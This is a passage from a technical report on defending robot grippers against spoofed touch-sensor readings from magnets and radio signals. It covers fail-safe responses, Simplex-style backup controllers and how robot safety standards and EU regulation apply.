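where k is the stiffness of the contact, including both the object and the finger pads, and d is the distance by which the fingers have compressed it. A self-locking gripper does much the same when it loses power. If k is 2,000 N/m for the example box, the usual grip of 1.3 N compresses the contact by 0.65 mm. Freezing keeps it there, whatever the sensor reports next.

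Freezing also preserves a bad grip, so it works badly against a magnet on the box. The magnet distorts the reading before the fingers arrive, so the robot may never have had a good grip. Freezing works well against radio interference that starts after the grip has settled, as long as the robot notices quickly.

Even a good grip may weaken. If the cardboard slowly gives way and its stiffness k falls by a quarter, the force drops to 0.98 N and the box is about to slip. With a stiff object of 10,000 N/m, the grip loses 1 N if slack in the gears lets the fingers move back by 0.1 mm.

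### Holding a preset motor current

The robot can instead ignore its touch readings and drive the gripper at a motor current that suits the object. Unlike freezing, this can correct a grip that the attack has already distorted. If the current corresponds to 1.6 N on the example box, give or take 0.5 N, the true force will be between 1.1 and 2.1 N, just inside the safe grip range.

| True force when the robot responds | Freeze the fingers | Hold the preset current |
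|---|---|---|
| 0.7 N | The box keeps slipping | The grip recovers if the box is still between the fingers |
| 1.3 N | The grip holds | The grip holds |
| 2.1 N | The grip holds, with little margin | The grip holds, usually with more margin |
| 2.5 N | The fingers keep crushing the box | The grip loosens, but the damage remains |

This works only if the robot knows roughly what it is holding. With the same error, no preset is certain to hold the 200 g version of the box safely. To loosen a self-locking gripper, the motor has to turn backwards, because the lock keeps holding the force when the current is reduced.

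### Putting the load down

Lowering the load to the nearest support is often the best response because once a surface carries the weight, F_min falls to zero and the robot can open its fingers without dropping the load. Lowering a box by 50 cm at 0.25 m/s takes two seconds, so the robot still has to freeze its fingers or hold a preset current on the way down.

The arm also has to brake gently, because slowing a descent adds to the load on the fingers, as a quick lift does. For the example box, braking at 0.5 m/s² raises F_min from 0.98 to 1.03 N. Braking at 5 m/s² raises it to 1.48 N, which is more than the normal grip of 1.3 N, so an abrupt stop could make the robot drop the box even if nobody had tampered with the grip.

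The robot can detect when the load is resting on a surface by using a wrist force sensor instead of its tactile sensor, because the load's weight disappears from the wrist reading. If the object is very light, this change may be hard to distinguish from noise.

Releasing the load immediately makes sense if something is already supporting it. In a magnetic attack, the false reading begins while the fingers are closing, when the object is usually still on a table or shelf. If a cross-check catches the false contact then, the robot can open its fingers and leave the object where it is. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the box fell because the arm moved off with it.

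The robot can call a person to decide what to do next, for example by checking whether a container is leaking. It still needs the other responses to keep the load safe until the person arrives.

### Four loads, four answers

The table applies these responses to four loads. The choices are judgements, and the 2026 attack studies tested none of them.

| Load | First response | Next step | Response to avoid |
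|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, harmless object | Freeze, or loosen if the motor current suggests a hard squeeze | Lower it and let go | Tightening to be safe |
| Container of hazardous liquid | Hold a firm preset current | Turn it upright, lower it into a spill tray, call trained staff | Releasing it in mid-air |
| Battery cell | Stop tightening and freeze | Lower it onto a fire-resistant surface away from other cells, let go, keep people back | Continuing to squeeze |
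| Person's hand | Open the fingers | Keep the arm still until the person is clear, then call for help | Cutting power to a self-locking gripper |

A fragile, harmless object is the easiest case because neither crushing nor dropping it does much harm. If the motor current is ambiguous, the robot can reasonably risk holding the object lightly and lowering it quickly.

A robot holding a hazardous liquid should use a firmer grip, ideally on a rigid outer container. If it was pouring, it should turn the container upright before lowering it, because a tilted container would keep spilling on the way down.

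Where the robot puts down a battery cell may matter more than when it lets go. Releasing a failing cell can delay thermal runaway but increase the gas it gives off. A ventilated, fire-resistant tray handles both fire and gas better than a gripper. The robot shouldn't hand the cell to a person.

Opening the fingers is right when the robot has trapped someone's hand, but it may be wrong when the robot is holding up a patient's arm. In the second case, the robot should lower the arm onto the bed before letting go, unless the grip is causing injury. A care robot therefore has to distinguish whether it is only gripping a person or also supporting their weight.

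The robot also has to know which row applies before it loses its sense of touch. That information can come from the task plan or a camera. If a household robot can't tell whether it has gripped a cup or somebody's fingers, it should let go, because a broken cup is much less serious than an injury.

For walking robots, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) similarly recommends choosing the fallback according to the robot's state instead of using a generic stop. It describes how a false obstacle could trigger an emergency stop on stairs and make the robot fall within half a second.

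### The Simplex design

The robot needs software that can carry out these responses when its normal controller has failed or acted on false data. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex one. Crenshaw (2008) credits a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha with describing this kind of switching.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) divides the design into three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal work and can be as complicated as a neural network. A high-assurance controller does less but comes with safety guarantees, and a decision module chooses between the two. In the paper's version, a learned controller steers a delivery robot along a pavement until its next command would take the robot outside the region where a simpler path-follower can keep it safe.

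Aircraft use the same idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a very simple backup in Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to stop aircraft from flying into the ground.

A gripper's fail-safe controller could be a short program, but it must not use the tactile reading at any step. It could hold the motor at a preset current, lower the arm at a fixed speed, and open the fingers when the wrist sensor shows that the object's weight is gone. Engineers could check such a short program thoroughly, which is hardly possible for a learned policy.

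### What should trigger the switch?

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the system's state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A common method is to switch slightly before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region, leaving a margin for how far it could move in one time step.

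For example, if the grip force can rise by 1 N per second and the switch takes 0.2 seconds, the force can rise by another 0.2 N during the switch. The robot must therefore start switching by the time the force reaches 2.0 N to avoid exceeding the example box's limit of 2.2 N. The robot has less warning of a drop, because once the box starts to slide, it may be too late to stop the fall even while the box is still between the fingers.

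This calculation requires the true force, which a false reading hides. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the decision module relies on the same tactile sensor as the controller, an attacker can mislead both.

The robot should use evidence from other sensors to decide when to stop relying on touch, such as a lasting disagreement between the touch readings and the motor signals. It could also stop relying on touch if the readings disappear, freeze or reach impossible values, or if the wrist sensor registers a weight while the finger readings show no contact.

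In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves a general result about how many independent measurements are enough, for software that manages mobile phone networks. Suppose an attacker can falsify q measurements, and a safety monitor must never interrupt a system that is well within its limits. With noise-free measurements, the monitor can guarantee safety only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be calculated after removing any 2q measurements.

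Identifying one false sensor takes three independent measurements of the same grip force. If there are only two and they disagree, the monitor can't tell which is false, so it must either let the grip continue and risk crushing the box or interrupt a grip that may be good.

The best monitor in Al-Eryani's analysis interrupts normal operation whenever any state that fits the readings is too close to danger. In a simulated attack on a network with a safety limit of 1, this monitor kept the peak at 0.58. A monitor that relied on the explanation the attacker wanted let the peak reach 52.9.

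Measurements that the attacker can't alter help even more. In one of Al-Eryani's networks, the monitor could tolerate six falsified measurements instead of two once it had three trusted counters. Those three counters could determine the state by themselves. A motor-current sensor might provide a similarly trusted measurement for a gripper, but only as far as its accuracy allows.

### How well does switching work on a robot?

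The closest test used false camera images rather than false touch readings. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm reaching for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. Partway through, an attacker replaced the live images with a recording.

One defence added small, secret, random movements to the robot's commands and checked whether the camera images showed the matching response. Recorded images would not show it, because the camera captured them during different movements. When the software had been more than 90% confident of an attack for long enough, it switched to a controller that used the joint sensors to bring the arm smoothly to rest.

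The robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 runs without the switch and in none with it. The switch raised the reported minimum clearance from 2.3 to 12.2 cm. The detector depended on the secret movements and caught none of the 30 attacks without them.

The results are encouraging for an arm but less so for a gripper. Detection took a median of 1.23 seconds. In that time, a grip tightening at the average rate of a normal grasp in Zhang and colleagues' trials would raise the force on the example box from 1.3 to about 2.4 N and crush it. The detector also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, and 2 of the 30 switches in the safety test came before the attack began. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the joint sensors are trustworthy and don't claim a formal guarantee. A stopped arm may still be in the way if the person keeps moving.

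### When should touch control resume?

Switching back to the complex controller too early can make the robot alternate between controllers and become unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. Jäger and colleagues therefore require the backup controller to run for a minimum time, called the dwell time, before the robot can switch back.

A dwell time alone isn't enough to protect a gripper, because an attacker could turn a transmitter off, wait for touch control to return, and turn it on again while the robot is carrying something. It is safer to stay with the fail-safe controller until the load is on a support and the fingers are empty.

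The robot could then test its sensor. A reading other than zero with the fingers open would reveal a steady bias. Pressing on a block of known stiffness would show whether the sensor's readings were too high or too low by some multiple. Neither test would detect a magnet on the object, because the magnet would no longer be near the sensor. If the sensor passes both tests, the robot should set the object aside for inspection instead of trying to grip it again.

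### What attack recovery can guarantee

The mathematical proof behind a recovery method may not cover falsified force readings. Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, studied attackers who take over some of a machine's actuators, such as its motors, while its measurements stay accurate.

One method tracks how quickly the system is approaching the edge of its safe set. If it approaches too quickly, the software treats this as an attack and switches the secure actuators to a safe control law. The system provably stays in the safe set if it starts there and three assumptions hold. Disturbances must be limited, the designer must know which actuators are vulnerable, and near the edge the secure actuators must be able to keep the system safe whatever the others do. The software stays in safe mode for the length of the longest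 attack the designer expects, rather than trying to detect when the attack ends.

The only test of the method used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four motors, with one motor under attack. With recovery switched on, the drone hovered near its target height of 5 m, but it gave up control of which way it was facing because three motors couldn't control everything. Without recovery, it crashed. An earlier method, which treated the drone as always under attack, controlled it so cautiously that it crashed even when nobody was attacking it. This is a good argument for switching to recovery only when necessary.

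This guarantee doesn't hold when touch readings are false. A constant bias doesn't change how fast the reported force rises or falls, but it makes the distance to F_max wrong, so the software might respond too late. The method also wouldn't help much against an intruder who controlled the motor, because a simple gripper has only one motor, which would leave no secure actuator.

Garg and colleagues called safety under sensor attacks an open problem. The later work on redundant sensors has solved part of it for linear systems. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) also avoid checking every possible group of falsified sensors by calculating a cautious bound on what is safe directly from past readings and commands. Their method is faster, but it can restrict the system more than necessary, and they compared it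 with other methods only numerically. It still needs spare sensors, which most grippers lack.

### Can an attacker trigger the fail-safe on purpose?

Jamming a sensor takes less precision than biasing it, and Wang and colleagues jammed most of the sensors they tested. If the robot switches to a backup whenever readings disappear, the attacker decides when it switches. Al-Eryani reaches the same conclusion for networks. If an attacker pushes the system to the trigger point, even the best monitor can't keep the backup from taking over.

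A fail-safe that an attacker can trigger is acceptable only if it is harmless at the worst possible moment, such as when a vial is at its highest point or the arm is passing over somebody's head. The quadruped on the stairs would fail this test, and so would a gripper that opened whenever its sensor stopped sending readings.

Designers can check in advance what would happen if the fail-safe took over at each point on a route. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes a similar check during operation, which allows the complex controller's next command only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. A robot carrying a hazardous liquid might then avoid crossing a gap with no surface below, or take a longer route past a row of spill trays. If no route passes the check, the robot shouldn't do the task by touch.

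Even a harmless fail-safe lets the attacker waste time. If putting the load down and testing the sensor takes 30 seconds, an attacker who triggers one stop a minute halves the robot's working time. If a person has to inspect the robot for five minutes after each stop, twelve stops an hour are enough to keep it idle.

Some of this loss is avoidable. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) suggests that a car should brake hard only if an apparent obstacle persists, and should slow down when its perception becomes unstable. A gripping robot could likewise slow its arm when its force readings first look wrong, and put the load down only if the problem continued. This would reduce the loss from brief glitches but wouldn't stop sustained jamming.

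The robot could also keep doing jobs that don't need touch, such as moving sturdy boxes with a fixed grip, while people or other robots handle fragile items. Staff should treat repeated stops in one place as a possible attack and look for a transmitter, since restarting the robot each time would give the attacker another chance.

For most goods, a delay is better than a crushed object. Stopping is a worse choice when the delay itself causes harm, for instance if the robot is helping a patient out of bed or delivering an urgent drug. Those jobs need a person close enough to take over.

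## What do safety standards and laws require?

Safety rules for robots exist mainly to protect people, so few of them apply when a false reading only ruins a parcel. Where someone could get hurt, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will probably require manufacturers to guard against radio signals and magnets. The detailed standards help manufacturers much less, because they focus on faults and software and often assume that strangers can't get near the robot.

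### What ISO 10218 asks for

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition in two parts in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot alone. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete installation, including the gripper, and matters most to integrators, the companies that set up a robot for a particular job.

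ISO 10218 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The US and Canada adopted the previous edition as national standards, and The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes plans to do the same with the new edition.

Part 1 has a clause on power loss. An annex to the European edition of Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), links one of that part's clauses to EU requirements on power failure and falling objects. Under those requirements, a gripper must not drop an object when the power fails if the fall could hurt someone. A gripper that lets go in an emergency stop may therefore need a lock, or a barrier that keeps people away from the load.

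ISO 10218 also sets reliability requirements for safety functions, which are functions whose failure could put someone at greater risk, such as a speed limit near workers. The new edition divides robots into two classes with different requirements. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, grades safety functions from a to e, and grade d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. That figure describes parts that break by chance. A magnet can falsify a sensor's readings without breaking it, so a good grade is little evidence that a safety function resists spoofing.

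The reliability requirements apply when a robot relies on touch to protect a person, for example by stopping its arm when it bumps into someone. A touch reading that only protects fruit from bruising isn't a safety function, so the requirements don't cover it.

ISO's new cybersecurity requirements apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the safety of industrial robots. They therefore cover attacks that could make an arm hit a worker, but not attacks that could only make it crush goods such as strawberries.

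### The 140 N limit

Part 2 includes force limits for robots that may touch people, which aim to keep contact below the threshold of pain. According to Robotiq, the limit for hands and fingers is 140 N in quasi-static contact, which is a steady squeeze, as when a gripper traps a finger, rather than a brief knock. The limits appear in an informative annex, so they are guidance rather than requirements, but Robotiq describes them as the industry benchmark.

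The limit is too high to protect delicate objects. It is 40 times the force that damages a strawberry (3.5 N, according to Langens) and more than 100 times the upper limit for tofu in Han's tests.

A 140 N force limit can protect a person from a false reading if the gripper stays below it even at full force. Robotiq tested its Hand-E gripper by closing it at full speed and force on a force sensor, with padding and springs that imitated fingers, hands and lower arms. The force stayed below 140 N with no safety functions switched on. Since the gripper was already squeezing as hard as it could, a false touch reading couldn't have raised the force. A stronger gripper that stays below 140 N only because its controller relies on a tactile sensor could exceed the limit if that sensor's reading were false.

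Robotiq's result applies only to the standard fingers, because a harder or sharper fingertip could change it. The limit may also change, because work on a new document about contact thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN.

### Which robots does ISO 10218 leave out?

ISO wrote the standard for workplaces that keep the public out. Part 2 doesn't apply to medical robots, consumer products or service robots that the public can reach, so it excludes the care robots most exposed to spoofing. ISO doesn't count laboratory automation as medical, so a laboratory robot can fall within Part 2.

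Part 2 doesn't cover hazards from loads such as acids, molten metals or radiating materials, even when the load is the worst hazard in an installation that the standard otherwise covers. A robot that carries vials of acid could therefore meet every requirement in Part 2 although nobody had considered what happens when a vial breaks.

| Use or hazard | Position under Part 2 | Other standards or rules |
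|---|---|---|
| Surgery and rehabilitation | Outside the standard | IEC 80601-2-77 for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-78 for rehabilitation robots |
| Homes and public places | Outside the standard | ISO 13482 for personal care robots |
| Laboratory automation | Not excluded as medical | IEC 61010-2-081 for automatic laboratory equipment |
| Acids and other dangerous loads | Hazards from the load not covered | The manufacturer's risk assessment and chemical safety law |
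| Nuclear environments | Related hazards not covered | ISO 17874 for remote handling devices, plus nuclear safety rules |

These other standards fill the gaps in scope, but a standard for a type of robot doesn't necessarily address deliberate interference with its sensors.

Part 2 also excludes hazards from magnetic fields stronger than the manufacturer's specifications allow. Even a small magnet hidden under a label could produce a field that exceeds the sensor maker's limit a few millimetres away, and an integrator might argue that the standard doesn't cover the resulting hazard.

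### Rules for humanoids

A humanoid can fall over when it loses power, a hazard that a bolted-down arm doesn't have. According to a proposal for a new standard from BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial settings.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers industrial robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, and committee members were still commenting on it. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the work, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline, which would put publication around the middle of 2028.

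The draft won't fill most of the gaps described above. It leaves out robots in non-industrial settings, so a household humanoid would need a different standard. It also doesn't cover hazards from strong magnetic fields, nuclear environments or dangerous loads. ISO is also working on *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a set of requirements common to service and industrial robots, but this is only a working draft.

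China may move faster and make its rules mandatory. On 2 December 2026, Xinhua reported that the industry ministry would consult on plans to write nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including separate standards on electrical and mechanical safety. The ninth, on ethical design, would require the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. The consultation runs only from 3 to 9 December.

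### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation takes effect directly in every member state, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks and meet a list of essential health and safety requirements before selling it.

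A robot arm without a gripper or a task usually counts as partly completed machinery. The integrator who turns it into a working installation takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole machine, including the risk assessment. The company that made the tactile sensor may have no direct duty under the Regulation unless it sells the sensor as a safety component.

Following a harmonised standard, one the European Commission has listed for this purpose, makes compliance easier to prove because authorities then presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of ISO 10218 to the list in September 2026, but only under the old directive, and that list lapses on 20 January. ISO 10218 will keep this status only if the Commission lists it again under the Regulation. *Draft MEG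 meeting minutes* (2026), from the Commission's machinery expert group, describes publishing the first new list as a priority.

The Regulation excludes machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories, but not laboratory robots in general. It excludes nuclear machinery only where compliance might undermine nuclear safety. It also excludes household appliances covered by separate EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and a home robot might count as a household appliance.

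The European Union defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and this definition matters most for false touch readings. Under it, a robot that crushes a paper box creates no hazard unless something in the box can hurt somebody. Dropping is easier to bring under the Regulation than crushing, because the requirements for control systems explicitly require designers to prevent held objects from falling but don't mention squeezing them too hard. A crushed battery or vial would come under the general duty to prevent hazardous situations.

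### Does the Regulation cover a radio signal or a magnet?

Section 1.1.9 of the Regulation's Annex III, headed "Protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. It also requires that connecting another device to the machine doesn't lead to a hazardous situation.

The Regulation doesn't define corruption. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft European standard EN 50742, defines it as an accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data that could lead to a hazardous situation. The draft defines a connection as any link that can exchange information, such as a single wire or the wires of the power supply.

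Radio interference that garbles messages on a sensor's data cable fits this definition fairly well, because it changes data that already exists. A radio signal that shifts the voltage inside the amplifier is a harder case, since the reading is false before it becomes data. A magnet is the hardest case, because it exchanges no information with the robot and the sensor correctly measures the field it is in. A lawyer could argue that the force reading is still corrupted, but the draft's wording suggests that it was written with software and communications in mind.

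The draft's safeguards include authentication, software integrity checks and seals that reveal physical tampering. But a digital signature would also protect a reading that was already false when it was signed, and a magnet on a parcel can distort a reading without breaking any seal on the robot. The draft also requires software to reject input outside defined boundaries. That would catch the 173 kg reading from one of Wang and colleagues' sensors, but not an extra 0.4 N on the example box. At the highest security level, the checks must take context into account, which a manufacturer could do by comparing touch readings with motor current.

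The draft's lowest security level, which adds no specific requirements, is for completely isolated safety systems. Isolation protects well against hackers, but a robot is just as vulnerable to a magnet when it has no network connection.

One part of the draft would help if manufacturers applied it to spoofing. It doesn't allow designers to dismiss a threat on the grounds that nobody seems likely to target the machine. They may consider how hard an attack would be, but the lack of known attacks on tactile sensors wouldn't be enough reason to ignore the threat.

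The draft may still change. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported in October 2026 that a revised version was in its final vote.

Section 1.2.1(a) of Annex III fits spoofing much better. It requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The wording isn't limited to software, data or connections, and a magnet or radio signal is an external influence in the ordinary sense. The main dispute would be over whether the attack was foreseeable. Manufacturers would now find it difficult to argue that nobody expected a magnetic label to make a robot drop something, because researchers have published the attacks and demonstrated them on real robots. That argument was plausible before 2026.

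Section 1.5.11 also requires that external radiation not interfere with the machine's operation. This covers radio signals, whether or not the interference is deliberate, but not magnets, because a steady magnetic field isn't radiation.

| Provision | Radio signal | Magnet | Software intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption (1.1.9) | Arguable, and stronger if it garbles data | Probably not covered | Covered |
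| Malicious attempts (1.2.1(a)) | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| External radiation (1.5.11) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

These interpretations are judgements, since the Regulation doesn't yet apply and courts haven't ruled on it. All three provisions apply only where there is a risk to health, so they are relevant to a care robot or a robot that carries toxic vials, but not to one that packs strawberries.

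Where the law applies, a manufacturer has to meet its objectives, or come as close as possible if the state of the art makes one unattainable. Nobody has shown that a cross-check can reliably stop these attacks on a gripper, so a manufacturer could reasonably rely on force caps, sealed containers and keeping strangers away.

Another risk is that manufacturers will follow EN 50742 and do nothing more. CENELEC wrote the standard to support section 1.2.1(a) as well as section 1.1.9, so a company could complete its software checks, conclude that it had dealt with malicious attempts, and never test the sensor with a magnet. The presumption of compliance covers only what the standard covers, but someone working through a checklist may not realize that.

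The Regulation's record-keeping rules have a similar weakness. Machines must collect evidence of interference with their software, but an attacker who falsifies readings with a radio signal or magnet leaves the software unchanged. A more useful rule applies to machines whose behaviour evolves through learning. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the manufacturer must design the control system to record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. If the record included both touch readings and motor current, an investigator might be able to see that the two did not match.

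### What electromagnetic immunity tests check

Part 1 of ISO 10218 has a clause on electromagnetic compatibility for safety functions. Electromagnetic compatibility means that equipment works properly near other electrical equipment without disturbing it. In a typical immunity test, a laboratory exposes the product to a radio field of a set strength at a series of frequencies and checks that the product keeps working within limits agreed beforehand.

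These tests are good at finding products that would fail near a phone or a radio. Wang and colleagues note that modern electronics go through such testing and also rely on shielding and careful circuit layout. The team still biased all 15 commercial sensors it tested.

A tailored signal can disrupt a sensor that withstands the test signal. The attacker can search for the frequency that affects that sensor most, while the test moves through frequencies in steps and may miss a narrow band where the sensor is vulnerable. The attacker can also time the signal to match the sensor's scan, which can produce a steady false contact on a chosen row. A standard test signal is unlikely to do this because its fixed pattern isn't synchronized with the scan.

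An attacker standing close by could also expose the sensor to a stronger field than the test uses. The false offset grows with the square of the signal's amplitude, so a sensor that drifts by a harmless 0.1 N at the test level would drift by about 0.4 N at twice that field strength, which is enough to make the robot drop the example box.

A product can pass with a harmful error if the agreed limits are loose. Suppose a sensor measures up to 20 N and the manufacturer allows an error of 5% of full scale. The sensor would still pass if its reading shifted by 1 N during the test, although a reading 1 N too low would cause the robot to crush the box.

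Magnetic immunity tests have a different limitation. The usual test places the product inside a large coil that imitates the alternating field of mains wiring. This field is nearly uniform across a small sensor, so subtracting neighbouring readings cancels most of it. Subtraction is less effective against a nearby magnet, whose field is uneven. A sensor could therefore do very well in the test but still give badly wrong readings near a magnetic label.

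A spoofing test would have to search for the worst signal instead of applying a standard one. It would also have to measure the error in newtons while the robot holds an object and compare that error with the safe grip range.

### AI requirements move into the Machinery Regulation

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include AI that performs certain safety functions in machines. The EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* in July 2026 to avoid overlapping rules. It took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety.

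For machinery, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will come through the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add them to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by a delegated act, a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. The deadline is 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. EUROGIP says the existing safety requirements remain fully in force in the meantime.

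The new requirements could matter for robots that learn to use touch. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist inputs designed to make a model fail, and a falsified force reading would fit that description well. If the Commission carries this requirement over in full, a manufacturer whose AI performs a safety function may have to consider false touch readings even if those readings don't alter the software. But a learned policy that only decides how hard to hold a tomato probably won't count as high-risk, even if a magnet can easily falsify its force readings.
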